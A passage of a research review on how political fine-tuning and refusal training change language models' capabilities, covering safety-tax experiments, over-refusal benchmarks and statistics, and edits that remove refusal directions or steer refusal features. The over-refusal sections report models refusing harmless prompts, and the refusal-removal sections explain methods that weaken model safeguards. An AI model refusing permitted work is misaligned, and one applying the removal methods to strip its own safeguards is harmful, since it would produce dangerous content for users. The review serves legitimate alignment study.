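One explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then answers everything as that person would. Word association may better explain some of the effect. The right-leaning versions also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to prefer starboard to port, and the left-leaning versions became more likely to turn left. Preferences between east and west, which have no political meaning, stayed the same.

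To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one topic at a time, then compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer. About 4% of the neurons differed strongly between the two versions for all six training topics. When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the activity of neurons that differed on only one topic mainly affected that topic.

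If a general political leaning depends on such a small share of the neurons, changing that leaning need not affect arithmetic. However, the neurons in this comparison were selected for their role in politics, which doesn't show that they have no other role. Zhang and colleagues also kept these neurons fixed during training and report that the models lost no general usefulness. Keeping them fixed reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average, so training can evidently change a model's overall politics without changing these neurons.

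### Extreme replies

Some of the off-target changes would be unacceptable in a product. Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", drew 20 replies to each and had a judge mark the extreme ones. The original GPT-4.1 gave none. The version with right-leaning academic economics gave extreme replies 28% of the time, including claims that inherited differences explain gaps between ethnic groups. The country fan gave them 51% of the time. The left-leaning economics version gave them 1% of the time, but most of the questions name a social group, which leaves more room for right-wing extremism than for left-wing extremism. When pushed for hard-left answers, it wrote in favour of violent revolution.

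The balanced version helps separate the effect of the politics from the effect of fine-tuning. On 85 leading prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, the judge gave the original model an average extremity of 0.09 out of 1. The right-leaning economics version and the balanced version both scored 0.28. Fine-tuning had apparently made both less cautious, whatever the politics of their examples. The balanced version gave no extreme replies to the open questions, which did not invite them, so the 28% does seem to come from the right-leaning content.

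Tone mattered almost as much as content. Rewriting the right-leaning answers in the style of a chat assistant, with the same arguments, cut the rate of extreme replies from 28% to 2%. A plausible reason is that the model learned to be cautious as a chat assistant, and the assistant tone keeps it in that role, while academic prose or a country fan's banter takes it out.

These changes don't show up as an alignment tax on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. A company that wanted a chatbot with free-market views on tax would still see it as a drawback if the chatbot also produced theories about race unprompted. The company might not notice the problem, because the training data look harmless and the math score is unchanged.

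### When a changed answer is just noise

A model's leaning score can shift without the model acquiring new values. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on nearly 100 one-line answers naming a favourite sports team. One copy learned to support teams from the American South, and the other learned to support teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

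Both copies changed, but in much the same way. They became more supportive of both the right to bear arms and abortion. The original model gave over 95% probability to a single rating on eight of nine questions, whereas the copies spread their probability widely. Their explanations of unusual answers were often confused. The southern copy rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, but in one explanation called marriage equality "a basic human right".

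Terry suggests that the copies may have lost some of their ability to produce consistent ideas. This loss of capability would show up in the political test itself, and someone looking at an average leaning score could easily mistake it for a change of opinion. Terry ran no benchmark that could confirm the loss. Alternatively, the copies may have learned to state opinions, which the original usually denied having.

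The GPT-4.1 versions look more coherent. Right-leaning and left-leaning training moved them in opposite directions, and tests with and without a judge showed the same directions, a pattern that random damage would not produce.

### Whether falsehood or partisanship carries the cost

Graham and colleagues built three food-safety datasets from the same 100 questions. The first gives accurate answers in scientific language, the second gives the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine, and the third gives false answers, such as that raw milk contains enzymes that fight harmful bacteria. The model versions trained on these datasets scored 94.2%, 94.5% and 78.4% on GSM8K, respectively, so neither the subject nor the wellness tone explains the third version's 16.2 pp loss.

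Extremity doesn't explain it either. The country-fan version gave extreme replies to about half of the open questions, and its extremity score on the hard-right prompts was slightly higher than the false-food version's (0.65 versus 0.63). Yet it scored 95.5% on the GSM8K math benchmark, 0.9 percentage points above the original model.

That leaves falsehood as the likely cause. Training a model to assert what it has learned is false might teach it to answer incorrectly in general, including in arithmetic. The supplement advertisements are consistent with this explanation. They select facts to sell a product but contain no false claims, and the version trained on them also scored 95.5%.

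The evidence is limited, however. Only one dataset contained deliberate falsehoods, and the researchers report one GSM8K score for it. Its answers are also written in the voice of someone who trusts the senses over thermometers and thinks scientists worry too much about specific temperatures. A model that adopts this character might guess at a word problem instead of working through it, and so lose points without losing the ability to calculate. Graham and colleagues themselves link the loss to how far this version's outlook changed. It became much more credulous than the wellness version about history and the weather as well as health.

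Two further datasets could distinguish between these explanations. One would contain false statements that express no attitude, such as wrong capital cities, and the other false partisan claims, such as invented unemployment figures. The partisan answers that Graham and colleagues used were all factually defensible, so their result applies to training on facts that were selected and framed to favor one side. Anyone who trains a model on political propaganda would probably include falsehoods too, and the model might lose much more capability.

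### What one arithmetic test can show

GSM8K is an easy test for GPT-4.1. The original model got only about 71 of the 1,319 problems wrong, and most of the rest are probably easy enough that a slightly weakened model would still solve them. The 16.2 pp fall shows that the test can detect severe damage, but a loss confined to difficult problems might not lower the score.

Young's edit of Gemma 4 31B hardly changed its GSM8K score but cut a programming score by 53 percentage points. Fine-tuning on economics answers is a gentler change, but an arithmetic score can't rule out a similar loss. GPT-4.1 also doesn't produce the long chains of reasoning that seem most vulnerable, and Graham and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work.

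The Mistral results come from MMLU and HellaSwag, so the two experiments share no benchmark. They also differ in model size and number of examples. GPT-4.1 may have kept its ability because it is larger or because 200 examples changed it less than 2,000 changed Mistral, or it may have lost ability in ways GSM8K did not detect. Running MMLU on the same twenty versions of GPT-4.1 would inexpensively help narrow down these explanations.

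A breakdown by subject would be even more informative, but Taubenfeld and colleagues give only the totals. If a Republican version of a model lost its MMLU points mainly in law, its new opinions might be interfering with related knowledge. If it lost as many points in physics, the training had probably done general damage.

A partisan model is most likely to make new mistakes on tasks close to politics. Feng and colleagues traced political bias from pretraining text to unfair results in tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. A model that judges the same false claim differently depending on which party benefits has become worse at detecting misinformation, and testing it on arithmetic problems would not show this decline.

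## Training a model to refuse more

Developers, unlike hobbyists, usually change refusals by training a capable model to decline more requests. Since the first chat assistants, researchers have been measuring how much capability models lose from this training.

### The early record

When Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, its scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on the HellaSwag benchmark, and on translation from French to English. The training rewarded good answers to all kinds of customer requests, most of them for writing or ideas, so these results don't show how much training a model to refuse would lower its scores on its own.

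The team recovered much of the lost performance by mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training, so that some updates raised the reward while others kept ordinary web text probable. This reduced the losses on every dataset and lifted the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and labelers liked the answers as much as before. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The team also tried a stronger penalty on KL divergence from the original model, but it lowered the reward significantly and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. Mixing in pretraining text worked better than the stronger penalty, which suggests that forgetting caused part of the decline.

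Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that training models to be helpful and harmless made small ones worse on a wide variety of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed level when it also contained worked examples. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer the tester wants, so the training may mainly have taught the large models to give that kind of answer without them. Models already fine-tuned on code also got better at programming after the training.

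### The "Safety Tax" experiments

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that, unlike those above, write long chains of reasoning: s1.1-32B, LIMO32B and DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. Other teams had built all three by training the same Qwen chat model on worked reasoning, which weakened its refusals. The Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 test prompts, while s1.1-32B gave them to 60.4%.

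To restore the refusals, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses, going through the set five times. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, every response consists of the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. In SafeChain, a response reasons at length about the request before declining it. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in percent:

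| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 percentage points. Reasoning training had added only 22.6 points, so the model ended up below the Qwen chat model on all three tests. These losses are far too large to be sampling error. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Its 4.2-point loss on MATH-500 is just outside sampling error for two independent scores. Its losses on AIME (3 of 30 problems) and GPQA (14 of 198 questions) are within sampling error.

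For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report only GPQA. The changes in percentage points were:

| Model | GPQA, DirectRefusal | GPQA, SafeChain | Harmful answers, DirectRefusal | Harmful answers, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | −23.2 | −7.1 | −59.6 | −29.6 |
| DeepSeek 32B | −15.2 | −1.0 | −44.4 | −8.6 |
| LIMO32B | −14.6 | −8.1 | −28.3 | +1.0 |

The exception is DeepSeek 32B, which lost only 1.01 points, or two questions, with SafeChain. A larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses, and the researchers suggest that familiar text does less damage. They also point out that DeepSeek 32B gained less safety than s1.1-32B, so they still see a trade-off between safety and capability.

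LIMO32B doesn't fit that interpretation. SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8.1 points, or 16 questions, without making it safer. The drop could be sampling error rather than a real loss of reasoning ability.

One of the paper's examples, a test prompt asking for the "f word" in Spanish, shows how this can happen. The original s1.1-32B worked out the right word. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but wrongly concluded that Spanish has no such word beginning with f. The automatic judge marked both answers as harmful.

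### Replications in 2026

Xie and colleagues, whose team includes *Safety Tax*'s lead author, repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B. GPQA fell from 60.1% to 35.4%, almost the same drop as in the original experiment. MATH-500 fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, less than half the original loss, and the model solved only two fewer AIME problems. Both teams used the same number of passes and the same learning rate. The difference in math results may come from chance variation between training runs or from the later study's tests, which cut answers off at 5,000 tokens.

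They also trained the smaller s1.1-7B on two datasets that include reasoning. Responses in STAR-1 reason from written safety policies, and those in R1-ACT follow fixed steps to assess whether the request is harmful. The model's average on four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 40.7% with STAR-1 and to 21.1% with R1-ACT, which is close to the 18.5% that resulted from training on bare refusals. Some of these losses may have occurred because the model didn't give its answers in a usable form. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size.

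*Safety Tax* covered only supervised fine-tuning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, also tested reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a reward favours the safe ones. They applied five existing methods to DeepSeek's distilled models and averaged the scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500, MMLU and two programming tests. The changes in percentage points were:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
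|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (fine-tuning) | −2.49 | −4.04 | −4.65 |
| TARS (reinforcement learning) | +0.10 | −2.01 | −0.77 |
| Alpha-Align (reinforcement learning) | −1.96 | −5.55 | −8.99 |
| PPO with a safety reward | −1.85 | −3.40 | −1.14 |
| GRPO with a safety reward | −1.73 | −3.75 | −0.86 |

Fourteen of the fifteen averages fell, and the mean change across all fifteen was a drop of 2.9 points. AIME has 30 problems and counts for a fifth of each average, so most of these losses are individually within sampling error, though Alpha-Align's loss on the 14B model is larger than that. Together, the results suggest a real but modest loss of capability, much smaller than the one reported in *Safety Tax*. However, Sun and colleagues were promoting their own method and had no incentive to tune the competing methods carefully.

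They also used their own method on the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They say that general reasoning did not suffer, but the model's MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU has enough questions that this drop is more than sampling error. They report no long-reasoning scores for this model. Even these 2026 experiments use models from early 2025, so they don't show how much capability current models would lose.

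### Turning up the strength

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to vary the strength of alignment without retraining. They turned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, into chat models. They then added one layer near the input and trained only that layer, using direct preference optimization on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferred answers are more helpful, honest and harmless than the rejected ones. This training therefore covers much more than refusal, and the researchers don't report how often the models refused.

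At each step, the model calculates a raw score for every possible next token, once with the extra layer and once without it. The two scores are combined as follows:

combined score = λ × score with the layer + (1 − λ) × score without it

The extra layer has no effect at λ = 0 and its full trained effect at λ = 1. Higher values strengthen the effect beyond what training produced. If a token scores 3 with the layer and 1 without it, its combined score at λ = 2 is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

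The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU. It also includes Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares answers to difficult requests, as a measure of how far the intended behaviour changed:

| λ | Qwen GSM8K | Qwen MMLU | Qwen Arena-Hard wins | Llama GSM8K | Llama MMLU | Llama Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22% | 71.39% | 8.3% | 57.01% | 59.78% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.75% | 70.80% | 30.5% | 60.05% | 59.80% | 14.0% |
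| 1 | 72.71% | 70.37% | 45.1% | 60.65% | 59.91% | 24.4% |
| 1.5 | 68.99% | 70.03% | 50.8% | 57.92% | 60.04% | 29.8% |
| 2 | 65.50% | 69.31% | 50.3% | 54.74% | 60.01% | 34.3% |

Qwen lost 16.7 points on GSM8K but only 2.1 on MMLU. It had started with much better arithmetic than Llama, so its GSM8K score had more room to fall. Llama's MMLU score hardly moved, and its GSM8K score rose a little before ending 2.3 points below where it began, a drop within sampling error. Both models had the same kind of training on the same preferences, so the loss in capability evidently depends on the model as well as on the values it learns.

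Between λ = 1.5 and λ = 2, Qwen lost another 3.5 points on GSM8K without winning any more Arena-Hard comparisons. TruthfulQA scores rose throughout, by 4.7 points for Qwen and 6.8 for Llama. Some of Qwen's GSM8K loss may be due to format, because a more conversational answer is harder for a marking program to read. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many answers the program failed to parse.

The researchers did trace one other loss to its source. On MT-Bench, Qwen's score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.01 out of 10 at λ = 0 to 5.58 at λ = 2. In one case, the model solved a puzzle about coloured cars in a car park, but when then asked to list the car colours from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and listed popular car colours. It answered correctly once the researchers added "According to the above passage".

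UltraFeedback contains only single-turn conversations, so the researchers suspected that training on it had made the model less likely to use earlier turns. They repeated the experiment with an extra round of multi-turn training beforehand, and the second-turn score then fell only from 7.20 to 7.06. According to the paper, this run used a slightly older Qwen model, so the comparison may not be exact. Still, the result suggests that most of this loss came from the lack of multi-turn conversations in the training data, not from the values the model was trained to adopt.

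### Three explanations

Refusal and reasoning might use the same internal mechanisms, so that strengthening one weakens the other. Alternatively, any second round of training might make a model forget part of what it learned in the first. Or training on short refusals might teach a model to reason less on every question.

A formula from Sun and colleagues helps to relate these explanations. Let s be the list of small weight changes that would most improve the model on the safety examples, and r the list that would most improve its reasoning. For a training step of size η in the direction s:

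loss of reasoning ≈ −η × (s · r)

If s = (3, 1) and r = (−1, 2), s · r is −3 + 2 = −1, and the step lowers the model's reasoning by about η. If r were (1, 2), the product would be 5 and reasoning would improve. If the product is zero, a small step has almost no effect on reasoning, but a large one may still harm it, because the error in the approximation can grow with the square of η.

The direction s depends on everything in the training examples, including their length and wording, so a conflict between s and r doesn't show that refusal itself conflicts with reasoning.

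Reasoning models' reasoning scores fell both when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction and when Zhao and Dong retrained models to comply. A simple trade-off between refusal and reasoning can't explain this, because removing refusals should then improve reasoning. The scores could still have fallen because the two abilities share parts that break under any disturbance.

Xie and colleagues found that training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, and that training on 1,000 raised it to 99.5%. In a separate test, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of examples from 100 to 600. Most of the increase in safe responses therefore came from the first ten examples, while reasoning accuracy kept falling well beyond that point. They don't give reasoning scores for the ten-example models, so it's unclear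 whether those first examples reduced accuracy at all.

In one run, s1.1-7B was trained with a small adapter on reworded examples. It reached 98.7% safe responses with an average reasoning score of 59.2%, slightly above the original model's 57.8%. If the result holds, it contradicts the survey by Wang and colleagues, which defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss from safety training. The run needs repeating, because the model with a matching adapter trained on the unaltered examples had exactly the same scores as the original on three safety tests, as if the training had done nothing.

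Refusal training may reduce capability because new training makes a model forget some of what it learned earlier. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, training in reasoning undid much of the Qwen model's refusal behaviour, and training in refusal then undid much of its reasoning. Forgetting also fits the recovery of InstructGPT's scores with pretraining text and the repaired MT-Bench scores.

A skill learned from few examples might also be easier to lose. The s1.1 models learned to reason from about 1,000 worked solutions, and DeepSeek's distilled models from a far larger set. After training on STAR-1, s1.1-7B fell from 81.4% to 54.3% on MATH-500, while DeepSeek's 7B model fell only from 92.8% to 90.4%. Different teams ran these tests, so differences in training and test settings may account for some of the gap.

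If forgetting causes the loss, we would also expect practice in the old skill to prevent it. When Sun and colleagues left general reasoning problems out of their training mix, scores fell by 2.5 points on MATH-500 and by 3.6 on a programming test. Both drops are in the expected direction but within sampling error.

After DirectRefusal training, DeepSeek 32B scored 40.4% on GPQA, the same as the Qwen chat model scored before it was trained to reason. This suggests that DeepSeek 32B may have stopped reasoning, but that is an inference, because Huang and colleagues don't report how much the retrained models wrote on the benchmarks.

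An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows the effect of brevity without any refusals. They trained an extra layer for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on short solutions to mathematics problems, with the long reasoning before them removed. At λ = 1, the model's average output on AIME 2024 fell from 10,576 tokens to 619, and its accuracy fell from 51.7% to 11.3%. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.8% to 70.4%. Harmless mathematical examples can therefore do as much damage as bare refusals if they teach the model to skip its reasoning.

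Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy. The same team used a different method to cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output on AIME 2024 by about a third, and the model's accuracy rose from 30% to 41%. That model was learning from another that had been rewarded for correct mathematics.

Brevity can't easily explain the results for R1-ACT, whose examples contain reasoning but did almost as much damage as DirectRefusal. Its chains all follow the same three steps, so a model might still learn to stop early, but unfamiliar wording may matter more. Having s1.1-7B reword its training examples, which recovered most of the loss from bare refusals, also helped with R1-ACT, though much less with STAR-1. Xie and colleagues measured these losses in average reasoning accuracy, in percentage points:

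| Dataset | Original wording | Model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 39.3 | 9.1 |
| R1-ACT | 36.7 | 15.5 |
| STAR-1 | 17.1 | 13.7 |

The prompts and the number of examples stayed the same, and the share of safe responses changed by at most 3.2 points. So most of the loss from R1-ACT also came from how the responses were written. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a similarly good balance between safety and reasoning when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models write their own safety examples.

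Rewording doesn't fully separate familiarity from length, because a reasoning model asked to rephrase a six-word thought will probably write a longer one. It also leaves 9 to 16 points of loss unexplained, which could come from refusal itself or from any further training this intense. Testing this would require training the same model on 1,000 harmless prompts, each with a fixed short thought such as "I can answer this question!" and a brief, helpful reply. None of these teams reports such a comparison.

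## Over-refusal and the cost of withheld answers

A model can fail a question because it lacks the ability to answer, or because it has the ability but doesn't answer. Training that overwrites a skill causes the first kind of failure. Refusals and filters that block a question before it reaches the model cause the second. Most benchmarks count an unanswered question as wrong, so both kinds lower the score. Both also leave a biology student without the help they need on an assignment.

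According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is open only to approved users in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. If Fable blocks a question that Mythos answers correctly, the safeguards have withheld an answer the model is able to give.

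Withheld ability is much easier to recover than lost ability. A user can reword the question, a developer can loosen the filter, and anyone with the weights can try to edit the refusals away, but a lost skill needs new training. An edit that removes needless refusals could therefore make a model more useful even if it slightly damages the weights.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes XSTest, from 2023, as the first test suite designed for this purpose. It contains 250 hand-written safe prompts of ten types, including one that asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Another 200 prompts are unsafe, such as a request for the best way to destroy the boss's car. Without these, a model that answered everything would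 get a perfect score.

Later teams used language models to write larger sets. OR-Bench (2024) has about 80,000 prompts in ten categories, PHTest has 3,260 prompts, and OKTest has 350 safe questions. Many studies use OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of prompts that even leading models often refuse.

The usual score is the compliance rate, the share of prompts that the model answers. It should be high on harmless prompts and low on harmful ones. A program typically counts a reply as a refusal if it begins with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or a similar phrase. This method is quick but crude. For example, Wang and colleagues asked a partly edited Llama 2 7B how to cut the heads off fish it was helping to cook. The model replied that it was happy to help, then warned that beheading could harm the fish's health. The program would count that reply as an answer because it doesn't begin with a refusal phrase.

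### How closely over-refusal tracks safety

Two models can refuse harmful requests equally often and still differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 70B each complied with 5 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, but Gemma answered 60.9% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and Llama answered 4.7%. All five models in the tests complied with between 2 and 5% of the harmful requests, which is too narrow a range to show whether safer models generally over-refuse more.

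Within a single model, refusals of harmful and harmless requests are more closely linked. Wang and colleagues gave five models Llama 2's default system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe. Gemma's compliance with harmful requests fell from 5% to 4%, but its compliance with the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard fell from 60.9% to 25.0%. Three of the other four models also answered fewer of the harmless prompts, while Llama 2 13B answered slightly more. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in cybersecurity tests of its programming tool Claude Code, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

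The system prompt also lowered scores on ARC, the school-science test, by 5.6 to 8.4 percentage points in four of the five models. These losses are too large to be sampling error. Because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, the models must still have whatever they need to answer, so a model can evidently perform below its ability without refusing any questions.

### Removing false refusals with a single vector

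Abliteration removes the refusal direction, so it suppresses justified and needless refusals together. Young's edits, for example, reduced over-refusal in 41 of 42 copies. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove only the needless refusals. They first calculated the ordinary refusal direction, then a second direction in the same way:

false refusal direction = average activation on harmless prompts that look harmful − average activation on ordinary harmless prompts

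They used 128 prompts of each kind and kept only those harmful-looking prompts that the model was inclined to refuse. Removing this second direction from Llama 2 7B raised its compliance on OR-Bench-Hard from 14.8% to 100%, but also raised its compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. The two directions overlapped, so removing one also removed part of the other.

The remedy was to subtract the overlap before making the edit. Let v be the ordinary refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and w the false refusal direction. Then:

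w′ = w − λ × v(v·w)

With λ = 1, w′ is at right angles to v. Suppose v = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation is (3, 1). Removing w cuts the first entry, which carries the justified refusal, from 3 to 1.44. The corrected direction w′ is (0, 0.8), and removing it gives (3, 0), which leaves the first entry unchanged.

The protection is less complete in a real model because the refusal direction may differ across layers and token positions. Wang and colleagues correct w with the v from the same layer and position, but then remove w′ at every layer and position. Even so, Llama 2 7B's compliance with harmful requests rose only from 2.3% to 3.1% on the same test.

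To protect general ability, they also discarded any candidate direction whose removal caused a first-token KL divergence above 0.2. These are the results for all five models, in percent:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.0 → 5.0 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 52.1 | 47.9 → 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 6.0 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 66.9 → 66.7 | 53.9 → 52.8 |
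| Llama 2 7B | 3.0 → 5.0 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 47.6 → 47.2 | 44.9 → 44.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.0 → 4.0 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 53.6 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 46.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.0 → 5.0 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 63.8 → 63.4 | 53.7 → 53.5 |

On average, the edited models answered 26 percentage points more of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, and their MMLU and ARC scores each fell by 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues report that every change in general ability was below one point, although Llama 3's ARC score fell by 1.1. Each loss is small enough to be sampling error if the two scores being compared are treated as independent. But all ten scores fell, which would rarely happen by chance, so a small loss seems likely.

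The trade-off may still benefit users. If answering a prompt counts as much as getting a benchmark question right, a 26-point gain on one kind of question outweighs a 0.4-point loss on the rest once that kind makes up about 1.6% of a user's questions. Real questions are less likely to be refused than those in OR-Bench-Hard, so the true threshold is higher.

Wang and colleagues calculated the direction from OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and the gains were smaller on other tests. Average compliance rose by 12 points on 66 difficult safe prompts from XSTest but by only 2 on OKTest, where Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B each answered slightly fewer questions than before. Some of what the edit removed must therefore be specific to the kind of prompt in OR-Bench.

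Lowering λ leaves more of the overlap in place and makes the edit stronger. At λ = 1, Llama 2 7B refused to answer the question about fish heads, calling the practice unsafe and unhygienic. It gave the muddled warning at 0.8 and plain instructions at 0.6. MMLU accuracy stayed level across these settings, but compliance with harmful requests rose as λ fell, quickly in some models and hardly at all in Llama 2 13B. For models other than Llama 2 13B, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping λ between 0.8 and 1.

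An earlier method, SCAN, uses a classifier to decide when to steer a model away from refusing. With SCAN, Llama 2 7B answered 91.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 85.2% with the single-vector edit. However, it scored 40.5% on MMLU with SCAN and 47.2% with the edit. Wang and colleagues copied SCAN's figures from the SCAN paper, so some of the MMLU gap may come from different test settings.

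They also tried adding the ordinary refusal direction to Llama 2 7B's activations to make it safer. MMLU and ARC scores fell, but a TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to as much as 64.6 because the model declined to answer more often, which raises scores on that benchmark. This supports the suspicion that lower TruthfulQA scores after abliteration reflect less caution rather than less knowledge.

### Turning up a refusal feature

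O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found much larger losses when they strengthened refusals in Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, in this case at most 32 out of 24,576. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept or behaviour, so researchers can adjust one feature without disturbing the others.

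They gave the model one harmful request, for a manual on making a firebomb, and recorded which features were active in its refusal. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They raised candidates from this group one at a time and kept the feature that increased refusals most consistently. They then fixed its value at 10 or 12 whenever the model ran, whatever the topic. The results, in percent, were:

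| Test | Original | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

WildGuard includes adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one sound suspicious. At the higher steering setting, the model refused two thirds of the harmless adversarial prompts. Its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its benchmark answers, so over-refusal can't explain the lower scores. Steering didn't change the weights, so removing it would restore the original scores.

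O'Brien and colleagues suggest that features for refusal may be deeply entangled with general ability. But scores also fell when they steered a feature related to philosophy. Fixing any feature at a high value pushes every activation in the same direction, even on an arithmetic problem, and later layers may handle such unusual inputs badly regardless of what the feature represents.

That would also explain why the single-vector edit did so much less harm. Removing a direction takes away only what an activation already contains, whereas holding a feature at a fixed value adds it to activations that had none. The addition experiment on Llama 2 7B also supports this explanation. The two studies use different models and move refusal in opposite directions, so they don't show that sparse autoencoders are a worse tool than single vectors.

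The same study tested two alternatives. A method that made Phi-3 Mini pay more attention to a safety instruction raised its refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts to 91.6%, about the same as fixing the feature at 10. It also reduced capability by about as much, with scores of 56.3% on MMLU and 69.1% on GSM8K. The safety instruction alone raised refusals of unsafe prompts only to 69.5%, but MMLU stayed at 68.0% and GSM8K at 83.5%. However, the instruction alone made the model refuse 55.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, more than either feature setting did, so much of the harm it caused would not show up on a capability benchmark.

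### From refusals to safe partial answers

OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle borderline requests when it released GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). This made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave detailed figures in reply to a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

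The newer method judges the reply instead. A model can answer fully, give general guidance without the details that would help someone cause harm, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and another scores it from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h). The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a borderline question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Both get an overall reward of 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, so training favours it. Clear explanations and useful alternatives also raise the helpfulness score, so a good refusal can get a higher reward than a curt one.

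In its rules on illicit behaviour, OpenAI replaced a ban on anything resembling instructions for wrongdoing with a ban on replies that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model may therefore outline the methods car thieves commonly use but not coach someone through a theft. It should still refuse if the user states a harmful aim.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change in two ways. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the kind of safety training, and they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. Human reviewers then judged replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing which model wrote them:

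| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Automatic graders gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, safety improved on prompts with unclear intent and stayed about level elsewhere, except for a slight drop on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

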